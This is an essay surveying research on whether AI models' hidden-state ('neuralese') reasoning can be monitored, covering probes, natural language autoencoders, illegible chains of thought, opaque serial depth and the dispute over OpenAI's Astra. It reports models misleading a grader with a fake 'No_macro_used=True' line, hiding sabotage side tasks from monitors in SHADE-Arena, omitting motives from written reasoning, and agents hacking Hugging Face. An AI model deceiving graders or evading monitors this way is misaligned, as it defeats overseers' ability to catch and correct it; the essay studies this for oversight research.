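The same test shows that a correct reading can mislead, because the model's task may not depend on the word that appears in the lens. When Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the model had to do next. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name an author who wrote in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

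The lens also misses a lot. A small set of its word directions never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a hidden state, and each direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic version has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens. Still, the small part it captures seems to matter for safety. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" when a model recognised that it was being tested, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that developers had trained to write malicious code.

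### Translators that write sentences

A list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "Tests", "fail" and "hide" could come from a plan to hide a failed test or from a decision to report one. Some researchers therefore train a language model to describe hidden states in sentences.

SIM-CoT's helper network can serve as a translator because it turns each vector into a written step. In arithmetic, a reader can check its output against the problem. Ferreira and colleagues give an example in which the right solution was 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The decoded steps included 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, but also 16 × 2 = 32 and 24 − 8 = 16, which are unrelated to the problem.

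The decoder failed on everyday questions. When the model was asked where the United States keeps its strategic gold reserve, with a hint that pointed to Fort Knox, it answered correctly, but the decoder produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". The decoder gave almost the same sentence for a question about snakes on mountains. People would spot this failure at once, but a decoder that wrote a sensible sentence about gold without drawing on the vectors would be much harder to catch.

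A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's questions about a hidden state, but a question can suggest its own answer. When Anthropic's team trained such oracles, simple changes of wording raised or lowered their scores by about 10%. When questioned about a request to get past electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

Natural language autoencoders get around the lack of correct translations to learn from. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what a hidden state really encodes, so nobody can mark a description of it directly. Anthropic's researchers instead train two models together. One turns a hidden state into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from those paragraphs alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have preserved most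 of its content. The measure of success is

share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of hidden states from their mean)

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on this measure, so the descriptions did not capture 20% to 40% of the variation.

The method found misbehaviour that the model's text did not reveal. One of Claude Mythos Preview's training tasks forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. It gave no reason, but the descriptions of its hidden states referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. In another audit, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user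 was a Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

A reconstruction can be good even when the description is misleading, because the two models could develop a private code, which may or may not look like English. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers now begin by training both models on ordinary summaries. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

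Researchers can also check a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the vector and used the difference to steer the model. At a suitable steering strength, about half of the model's completions changed as intended.

Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. Deleting a true statement usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too erratic to use for checking single statements. Readers can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but they have no similar way to check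 a claim that the model wanted to deceive someone.

The descriptions are also long, at about 500 tokens each. Describing 1,000 silent vectors would take half a million tokens, far more than the written reasoning they replaced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for covering every token of a text much longer than 10,000 tokens, so an overseer would have to sample tokens and could miss things. In a test where Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, some responses openly mentioned that the situation might be a test. Descriptions of 50 random tokens per response picked this up less often than reading the text did.

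### Why a model can't just translate its own vectors

A model that can reason in vectors and also writes good English can sometimes say what the vectors mean when asked. Anthropic's J-lens researchers inserted the direction for "lightning" into Claude's hidden states while it read a question about whether it had detected an implanted thought. When they began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected one, Claude named lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the right one in most trials.

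But a model can use information without being able to report it. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part that the J-lens could express in a few words and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation. Inserting it produced correct reports nearly as often as inserting the lens direction itself, while inserting the remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. A model that reasoned in vectors might do much of its reasoning with information it could not report.

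Asking a model about its reasoning can also set off a new calculation. When Claude continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The answer was correct, but it doesn't show that the model had been thinking "46" while it wrote. Likewise, when someone asks a model why it recommended a product, the model may work out a reason only after the question.

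Feeding the vectors back to the model to read doesn't solve this either. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a hidden state from a middle layer to a copy of the same model without further training, the copy wrote nonsense because it had never received such a vector as input. A Coconut-style model does receive its own top hidden states as input, but it has learned to continue from them, and nobody has trained it to describe them. That training would need either correct translations, which don't exist, or an indirect test, such as whether the vector can be rebuilt from the description.

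*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes training another model as the translator. This also helps with honesty, because a model with a hidden motive has an incentive to leave it out of its own translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their describing model may be more honest than the model it describes, because it receives a single vector without the surrounding conversation and its training rewards a full account. But the describing model starts as a copy of the model it describes, and may share its blind spots. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when researchers can find it by analysing the hidden states directly.

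## Hidden reasoning in models that write in English

Probes and translators recover only part of what a model computes in vectors. Written reasoning is incomplete too, so neuralese should be compared with the English that models actually write. A model can leave some of its computation out of the text, write steps that have no effect on its answer, or use words in ways that readers don't understand.

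### What a readable text can hide

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, describes computation that did not appear in the model's text. Mythos 5 sometimes stopped work on a task early. Readings of its hidden states linked the decision to fatigue or a shortage of tokens, but the model mentioned neither. It was also polite to some users whom its hidden states represented as abusive.

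It is hard to say how common this is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for a later version, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the 43% includes transcripts in which the model wrote down its suspicion, so the unwritten share could be much smaller.

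A chain of thought can also describe work that the model isn't doing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 answered a logic puzzle. The model's hidden states already favoured the final answer at the first step, but it kept writing as if it were still working the puzzle out.

The clearest example of drifted meaning comes from a card puzzle in Mythos 5's training. The model wrote "9♥-celled", apparently to record that it had moved the nine of hearts to a free cell, a space that temporarily holds a single card in some kinds of solitaire. No dictionary lists "cell" as a verb in this sense, though a card player could probably guess what it means.

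A model could also deliberately write coded text that looks innocent to people but means something else to another model.

A reader can see that "celled" is odd and look into it, but nothing in the text shows when the model has left out a motive or included a step that had no effect.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer

Li and colleagues looked for such steps in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using seven sets of reasoning problems. They divided each chain of thought into steps and used the logit lens at the end of each step to read token probabilities from the hidden states. They counted the model as settled on the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether the text had stated it yet. On average, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

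The researchers' detectors flagged 168,302 mismatches, but in most of them the text didn't contradict the model's internal answer. In 58.0%, the internal reading had stabilised and the model kept writing. Another 19.9% were sudden changes in the reading with no matching change in the text.

To test whether the extra writing affected the answers, the researchers cut some chains of thought short. Cutting at one of these apparently idle steps gave 7.8 percentage points more correct answers than cutting at a random step. They also replaced the text of some steps with other text. Replacing idle steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. A good deal of the writing was therefore unnecessary for the answer.

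The figure of 61.9% measures timing, not honesty. A student who sees the answer to a sum at once and then writes out the working would score badly, even if every line of the working were correct. The figure is also an average across tests with very different results. The nine models averaged 78% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 27% on ProsQA, the logic puzzles from the Coconut experiments.

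Some of the differences look suspicious. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 both scored about 90%, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 19%. Such a large gap between such similar models is more likely to come from the measurement than from a real difference in how they reason.

Chains of thought tended to improve accuracy most on the tests where the timing agreed least. This is some evidence against the idea that a model's text is most revealing when the model needs it, although ProsQA accounts for much of the pattern. Li and colleagues don't conclude that long chains are empty, and they cite work by Boppana and colleagues that found a more mixed picture. Models in that work also continued writing after settling on an answer, especially on easier tasks, but their answers really did change partway through some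 harder ones.

None of these problems gave the models a reason to conceal anything. The study shows that a chain of thought is a poor record of when a model reached its answer, but it provides much less evidence about whether a model planning sabotage would mention the plan.

### Strange words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its chain of thought. In a joint study of scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the word "overshadow" appeared there up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common when o3 answered science questions than when it was tested for scheming, so it doesn't seem to use them to hide bad intentions. Excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the evaluator METR published contain some of the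 same words, including "marinade" and "illusions".

Apollo also counted reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, they made up 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The figure for a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%.

The increase is less serious than it sounds. Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, so a translation program could translate most of them. They were also more frequent when the reasoning had broken down into loops. "Overshadow" is harder to deal with than the foreign words, because it is already English and often has no obvious meaning where it appears.

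### The card puzzle in Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Some people said Anthropic's model had invented its own language. The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a passage about such text from Anthropic's report on the model. In the report, Anthropic calls it "illegible reasoning".

The company had used other Claude models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In a few reinforcement learning environments, long attempts contained invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The model usually returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. The worst case was the card puzzle, where most long attempts near the end of training began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible.

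Anthropic published one extract, which it calls extreme. A patient reader can decode parts of it. "K♣→t2" presumably moves the king of clubs to the second pile, cards in curly brackets seem to occupy the free cells, and a skull marks a dead end. Other parts, such as a string of repeated Fs, have no obvious function. The extract looks more like a player's private notes than a new language. A translator can also check guesses against the rules of the game.

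The extract also sounds very human. The model calls the jack of diamonds "THE-NEW-CANCER", swears in German ("verdammt") and ends with a long "AAARGH". This matters for the argument that a model could leave human characters behind by giving up human language. One extract can't show that the model had adopted a persona, but this one is far from ordinary English and still reads like the thoughts of an exasperated card player.

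The finished model's reasoning is much easier to read. Anthropic describes it as somewhat denser than earlier models' reasoning, with more jargon and a telegraphic style, and in rare cases almost completely illegible. Anthropic also ran a set of OpenAI's tests, which pose math and physics questions with a few known solutions and check whether the reasoning mentions one of them. Mythos 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models.

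Illegible thinking has not increased steadily across the models that followed. *claude sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes Anthropic as seeing some increase in Claude Sonnet 5, mostly as highly compressed passages. But Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports less illegible and unfaithful thinking in those models than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5, though slightly more than in Claude Opus 5.

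### Whether rewards push text away from English

Researchers disagree about what causes the strange text. Some think that reward training produces it by default, because rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep words to their ordinary meanings, and penalizing long reasoning encourages abbreviation. The mixed languages in DeepSeek R1-Zero's reasoning fit this view. OpenAI also found that new terms appeared in its models' reasoning, and that some changed meaning, during capabilities training. Safety training came later and seems to have caused most of o3's repetition.

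Others see the strange text as a side effect of clumsy training. They point out that o3's reasoning is unusually hard to read, while models such as Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi reason in much plainer text. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reward training. The strange text is also often wasteful. In one trace, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. Good training should remove such habits, because they use tokens without increasing reward.

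On this view, the style of a chain of thought depends mainly on the examples of reasoning a model sees before reward training begins. Later OpenAI models may have picked up o3's vocabulary because they learned from its traces, though nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Both accept that the repetition in o3 is probably useless, and its link to safety training suggests that rewards for correct answers didn't cause it. Shifts in meaning differ because an abbreviation like "celled" saves tokens, so a training process that works well might produce more of them. The notes in Mythos 5's card contain both useful shorthand and text that seems to serve no purpose, which is evidence against the idea that only OpenAI's models have the problem.

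Sceptics of the default-drift view fairly object that no model could count against it if supporters treat illegible models as confirmation and assume that developers must have intervened in legible ones. R1 illustrates the difficulty. DeepSeek took steps to make it more readable than R1-Zero, and some regular users find its reasoning clear. But in the researcher Arun Jose's ratings of illegibility, R1 scored 4.30, not far below R1-Zero's 4.59. Either DeepSeek's steps did little or the ratings are unreliable, as some sceptics suspect.

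A controlled experiment would be more informative than further comparisons between companies. Researchers could give several copies of one open model the same rewards for correct answers, vary the examples of reasoning each copy starts from, and also reward some copies for readability. If the copies that started from readable examples kept their reasoning readable through long training that rewarded only correct answers, that would be strong evidence against the default-drift view.

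### Legible models may have been trained on their own reasoning

Claude's chains of thought are mostly readable, but this may not support the sceptics, because Anthropic has accidentally let its training process score some of them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed earlier, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. Anthropic disclosed these cases itself, and reports that further errors affected a small fraction of Mythos 5's episodes.

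A grader that sees the reasoning may give a lower score for alarming content, even if nobody has told it to. Showing it the reasoning doesn't mean that anyone rewarded plain English, however. Checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would almost certainly have revealed an error that affected 8% of episodes, since the chance of missing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that these accidents matter less than indirect training. Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers, and sometimes does its thinking in the answer. Training that makes the answers tidy and inoffensive may therefore do the same to the reasoning. A new model may also learn from an older model's reasoning and pick up its habits.

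If Greenblatt is right, Claude's readable reasoning is weak evidence about what reward training does by itself. But the card puzzle suggests that the indirect effect has limits, since the tidiness of Mythos 5's answers didn't carry over to its longest attempts.

More worryingly, such training might make reasoning readable but less candid. Greenblatt suspects that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's models, including o3, seem quite willing to write in their chains of thought that they intend to misbehave. A monitor might therefore learn more from o3's peculiar prose than from clear English that omits the motive, and a developer who judged monitorability by readability alone would wrongly rate the clear English higher.

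### Whether little would be lost by giving it up

Overseers might still lose a lot by giving up written reasoning, even if it is this unreliable. Researchers can test this by comparing what a monitor catches with and without the text.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. The model almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, but it succeeded 14.4% of the time when the monitor saw only its visible outputs. Although the written reasoning has gaps, reading it prevented nearly all of these successes.

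This protection is fragile. Anthropic used an automated search to find an instruction that kept the side task out of the model's reasoning, and the success rate rose to 9.2% even though the monitor could read everything. By that measure, reading the reasoning kept about a third of its benefit. These figures are rough because the test has only 24 tasks and the successes were concentrated in a few of them. On a similar test called Minimal-LinuxBench, Mythos 5 rarely succeeded whether or not the monitor saw the reasoning, so reading it could help less.

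The UK government's AI Security Institute was more pessimistic. It found that Mythos 5 could often complete both the main task and the harmful one without any written reasoning, although its attacks then tended to be less subtle. The model also followed 64% of instructions about what its chain of thought should contain, such as avoiding certain words, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos Preview. The institute expects Mythos 5 to be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic agrees that it is harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but considers it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier.

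How useful an imperfect record is also depends on what overseers use it for. Suppose a model writes down its intention to cheat in 30% of the cases where it cheats. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of ten reveals the intention is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A developer who reads the transcripts will probably discover the habit and can then look for its cause in training. But a monitor that has to stop a single irreversible action would find nothing in the text 70% of the time. The 97% figure is too high if the model omits its intention for the same reason every time.

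A better argument for giving up the text is that it can falsely reassure people in a way that a list of numbers would not. Someone who reads several paragraphs of careful checking may trust an answer more, even if the model had settled on it before writing them. But overseers can correct for this by treating an innocent-looking chain of thought as weak evidence, while still acting on an incriminating one. They can also test the text, as Li and colleagues did by cutting it short and comparing it with hidden states.

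Switching to vectors would not fix any of the faults in written reasoning. The computation that models now leave unwritten would stay unwritten, and so would the rest of their reasoning. When a word's meaning drifts in written reasoning, a reader can at least compare the sentences it appears in. The argument that monitors would lose nothing by the switch would hold for a model whose text had already stopped helping them at all, either because it could do serious harm without writing or because its writing no longer meant anything to them. Mythos 5 has moved somewhat in that direction, but on SHADE-Arena, hiding its reasoning still raised the rate of undetected success from almost zero to about one in seven.

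## How much silent reasoning to allow

Every language model does some reasoning silently, because nobody reads the calculations inside a single pass through its layers. Limiting this reasoning therefore requires a way to measure it. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth in March 2026. Redwood Research published a more specific version in September, days after a news report about OpenAI's Astra started a public dispute over how deep a model's silent reasoning should go.

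### Counting the steps between readable words

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest sequence of computation a model can do without passing through a step people can read. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one.

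Their smallest example is a network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units each, and outputs one number. In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a parameter (one step) and applies a simple function (one step). In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by parameters (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 47 operations in total.

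A model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of manageable size that computes the same thing. Size matters because a gigantic table of ready-made answers would make any calculation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is usually too hard, but any circuit that meets the definition's other requirements gives an upper limit. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out a limit of 11,662 steps by hand. They also released a program that calculates a limit in seconds, though its limits for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher.

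For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. A model with 50 layers, 8,192 numbers per hidden state and room for about a million tokens has a depth of 50 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 4,450. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, whereas doubling the length of the hidden state adds only four steps per layer. Layers are therefore a good shorthand for depth when comparing ordinary models.

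The depth figure depends on what counts as a single step. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 and Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counting both the same way.

### Which steps count as readable

The result depends even more on which steps people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a step is readable. One is to check whether someone who sees only that step can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at whether training pushed the step towards human language or something else.

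Sheffield and colleagues chose the second approach because it lets a company work out the depth before it trains the model. They count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The developers also must not have added outputs without such an origin, altered the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data, or passed gradients back through the tokens in training.

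The rule about other kinds of data closes a loophole. A developer could use a natural language autoencoder to turn each of a model's vectors into several paragraphs of English and then back into a vector. The reasoning would look like text, but if the paragraphs preserved the vectors almost perfectly, the model would work just as if it had passed the vectors on directly.

Ordinary post-training doesn't change the measure, even if it makes the chain of thought unreadable. Mythos 5's notes on its card puzzle would still count as readable, but the 64 invented symbols in abstract chain of thought would not. One reason for this approach is that a company can't know before training how legible its model's reasoning will be. Another is that requiring clean English would encourage companies to train the chain of thought to look clean, which could make it less honest. Sheffield and colleagues considered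 such a requirement and tentatively decided against it.

### Four loops or a thousand tokens

Suppose a model has 50 layers and writes a token after each pass. Its depth is 50 layers no matter how long its chain of thought is, because each token ends one stretch of silent reasoning and starts another. If it loops through all its layers four times before each token, the depth is 4 × 50 = 200 layers, the same as an unlooped model with 200 layers. If it feeds vectors from the top layer back to the bottom across 1,000 tokens, the depth can reach 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 layers.

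| What a 50-layer model does | Depth in layers |
|---|---|
| Writes a token after each pass | 50 |
| Writes a token after each pass, but training has garbled the text | 50 |
| Loops all its layers four times before each token | 200 |
| Reasons in six vectors, as CODI does | 300 |
| Reasons in 128 invented symbols | 6,400 |
| Feeds vectors back across 1,000 tokens | 50,000 |

The last row applies even if the model also writes a word at each position, as a full-bandwidth transformer does, because the calculation can bypass the words. Stored vectors also add to the depth, though text messages between agents and notes an agent keeps for later don't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model could extend a silent calculation from one task to the next without limit if it kept reading and rewriting a memory made of vectors.

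Knowing the number of loops isn't always enough to tell how much silent reasoning a model can do. Normally, a layer can use what the same layer computed for earlier tokens, but not what later layers computed. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a looped design in which different rounds share these stored results. An early round could then continue from the results of a late round at the previous token, and Sheffield and colleagues note that the depth of computation would grow with every token.

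The depth of ordinary models grows slowly by comparison. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, which would double it every three to four years.

### What depth leaves out

Depth limits how long a silent calculation can be, but two models of equal depth can differ greatly in how they use it. A company can train a model to fit several steps of reasoning into one pass without adding layers. Depth also doesn't show whether the model writes down its motives, or how well anyone can read what it writes.

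It can also make a model look worse than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure of about 100 steps that rescales a small table of numbers. This procedure accounts for about 12,200 steps (61 × 2 × 100), but each table holds only 16 numbers and the procedure has no learned parameters, so no scheming could take place in it. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

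DiffusionGemma counts as deep because it passes on vectors along with its drafts, yet Engels and colleagues found it about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model. A similar model that passed on only its drafts would count as shallow, but Sheffield and colleagues suspect its drafts would be harder to follow than a normal chain of thought.

Thousands of agents that exchange vectors could do an enormous amount of hidden work in parallel without any long run of consecutive steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation that a group can do without passing through readable text. They also want companies to disclose when they train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one, because the shallow model might learn tricks such as how to hide messages in its chain of thought.

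### The dispute about Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. According to Hashim, the story cited an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI used recurrent depth for only part of the architecture. Looping is commercially attractive because it makes a smaller, cheaper model perform better.

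Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood Research's paper on depth, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with a string of swear words. The group's AI 2027 scenario had neuralese arriving in March 2027.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Greenblatt's full statement, which is more measured. He thought the looping was probably limited and that Astra still relied on written reasoning, though less than before. His biggest concern was that OpenAI would scale up the looping until the model reasoned almost entirely in vectors. He had recently helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and he said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

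About four hours after the story broke, Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low, but still found the direction worrying and urged him to help set up an industry-wide standard.

If the figure is right, Astra is far from the kind of model AI 2027 describes. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 different layers once, and nobody would call a 120-layer model neuralese. A researcher who posts as xuan made this argument before Pachocki replied, and said that about 100 passes' worth of computation before each token would be more alarming. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was also not too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he saw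 a serious risk that developers would keep adding loops.

From this figure, outsiders know roughly how the two models compare in depth, but not how deep either is, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture. Open models have hardly deepened since GPT-4, except for China's recent Kimi K3. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. That would equal several years of ordinary growth, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold increase in the example above.

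### Whether any step is too many

Some critics would object even to a small increase in silent reasoning. As Hashim explains, they want to establish a norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance, and they think any exception would weaken it. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, predicted that OpenAI would say it was using only a little neuralese and then steadily use more, because there was no obvious place to stop.

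Looping makes it easier to add more silent reasoning. An ordinary model needs more layers, and so more parameters, to become deeper, whereas a looped model can run the same layers again. If its developers trained it to work with different numbers of rounds, as Geiping and colleagues did, they could have it run more rounds after release without training a new model. But looped models can be hard to train, which is why xuan doubted that Astra used very many rounds.

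A complete ban on loops would be simple to state, but it would prohibit running 60 layers twice and allow running 120 layers once. A limit on depth would treat the two alike. It would also provide the stopping point that Miles couldn't see, as long as developers agreed on the limit before they had a reason to exceed it.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI rejects the norm for a different reason. He thinks the chain of thought is too fragile a foundation for long-term safety, so coordinating everyone around it is a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a tool now just because it may break eventually, when nobody has a replacement. Both exchanges appear in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Shavit seems right for the next few years at least, since probes and translators still miss much of what a chain of thought reveals, but Achiam's concern is a good reason to keep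 improving them.

### Astra became harder to monitor anyway

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The top two rows show how often each model followed instructions about what to put in its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. The bottom row shows the difficulty, expressed as working time, of competition mathematics problems that each model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning.

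| Test | Tested by | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control over the chain of thought | UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics without written reasoning | UK AI Security Institute | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The institute warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases with unclear meanings, but was still generally understandable.

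Most of the decline in OpenAI's standard tests came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out information the monitor needed. The gap between Astra and Sol mostly closed when their chains were equally long, but not on every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. When instructed to evade monitors, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, though it couldn't hide reasoning that it needed to write down.

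Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than they had with Sol. OpenAI also judges Astra to be better aligned, and gives that judgment as its reason for releasing the model despite the decline. The judgment rests partly on reading chains of thought, so it becomes less certain as the chains become less informative.

OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributes the overall loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

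The loops may still have contributed, because extra depth is an obvious way to improve at solving problems without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress alone would have brought Astra to between five and nine minutes on the mathematics test. It concludes that something else must have changed, and mentions changes in training as well as loops. In the November version of their paper, Sheffield and colleagues still called the cause unclear, but considered the public evidence consistent with a significant contribution from greater depth.

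OpenAI could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, and comparing how much each can do silently. If the loops made little difference, limiting architecture would not have prevented the decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* regards this as the worst case, because every developer would then face the same decline as its models improved.

### Reporting depth

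Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 10, 2026) called on AI companies to report how deep their models are, share evidence about monitorability, and publish a policy on architectures that allow more silent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company weighs performance against monitorability and what evidence would convince it that a deeper design was safe.

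The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only inside a company. A company can abandon an unreadable design more easily at the prototype stage, and outside researchers would have time to study the problem before the design reached customers.

Outsiders could check the depth without seeing the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that evaluators interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. Interviews are weaker than inspecting the model, but they would make lying riskier because several people would have to maintain the lie. To check the evidence on monitorability, outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments. For example, they could train a model to carry out a forbidden side task and test whether a monitor that reads its chain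 of thought still catches it.

Redwood Research admits that companies would have to share some intellectual property. Competitors would learn little from a statement that a model is 2.3 times as deep as Gemma 3, but they could learn more from details about how agents share memories. Achiam argues that publishing technical methods helps dangerous capabilities spread, which is a reason to give evaluators the details and publish only the totals. The experiments would probably cost more than the depth calculations because they need computing time and skilled staff. Redwood Research suggests repeating them about every six months.

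Pachocki's statement about GPT-4 was a small step towards this kind of reporting, but it had no published method or outside check. Disclosure about monitorability is also incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural a model's reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much better they do when they can read the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

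Redwood Research's proposal doesn't set a maximum, so a company could make its model a thousand times deeper and still comply by reporting the change. Reporting would make the change public, but only a commitment or a law would prevent it.

### Microsoft's ban and other limits

According to *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026), Microsoft's draft code of conduct prohibits the company's models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Unlike a limit on one model's depth, the code covers messages between agents, but it binds only Microsoft.

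Whether anyone could verify compliance with the ban depends on the definition. The broad Microsoft definition that Baronchelli reports covers any reasoning hidden from humans. Taken literally, it would rule out every transformer, because each pass through the layers is hidden. Microsoft presumably means something narrower, and one way to specify it would be to set a maximum depth of silent reasoning. An evaluator could then check the architecture against that limit, but would need separate tests for garbled text, which the ban seems to cover and a depth limit does not.

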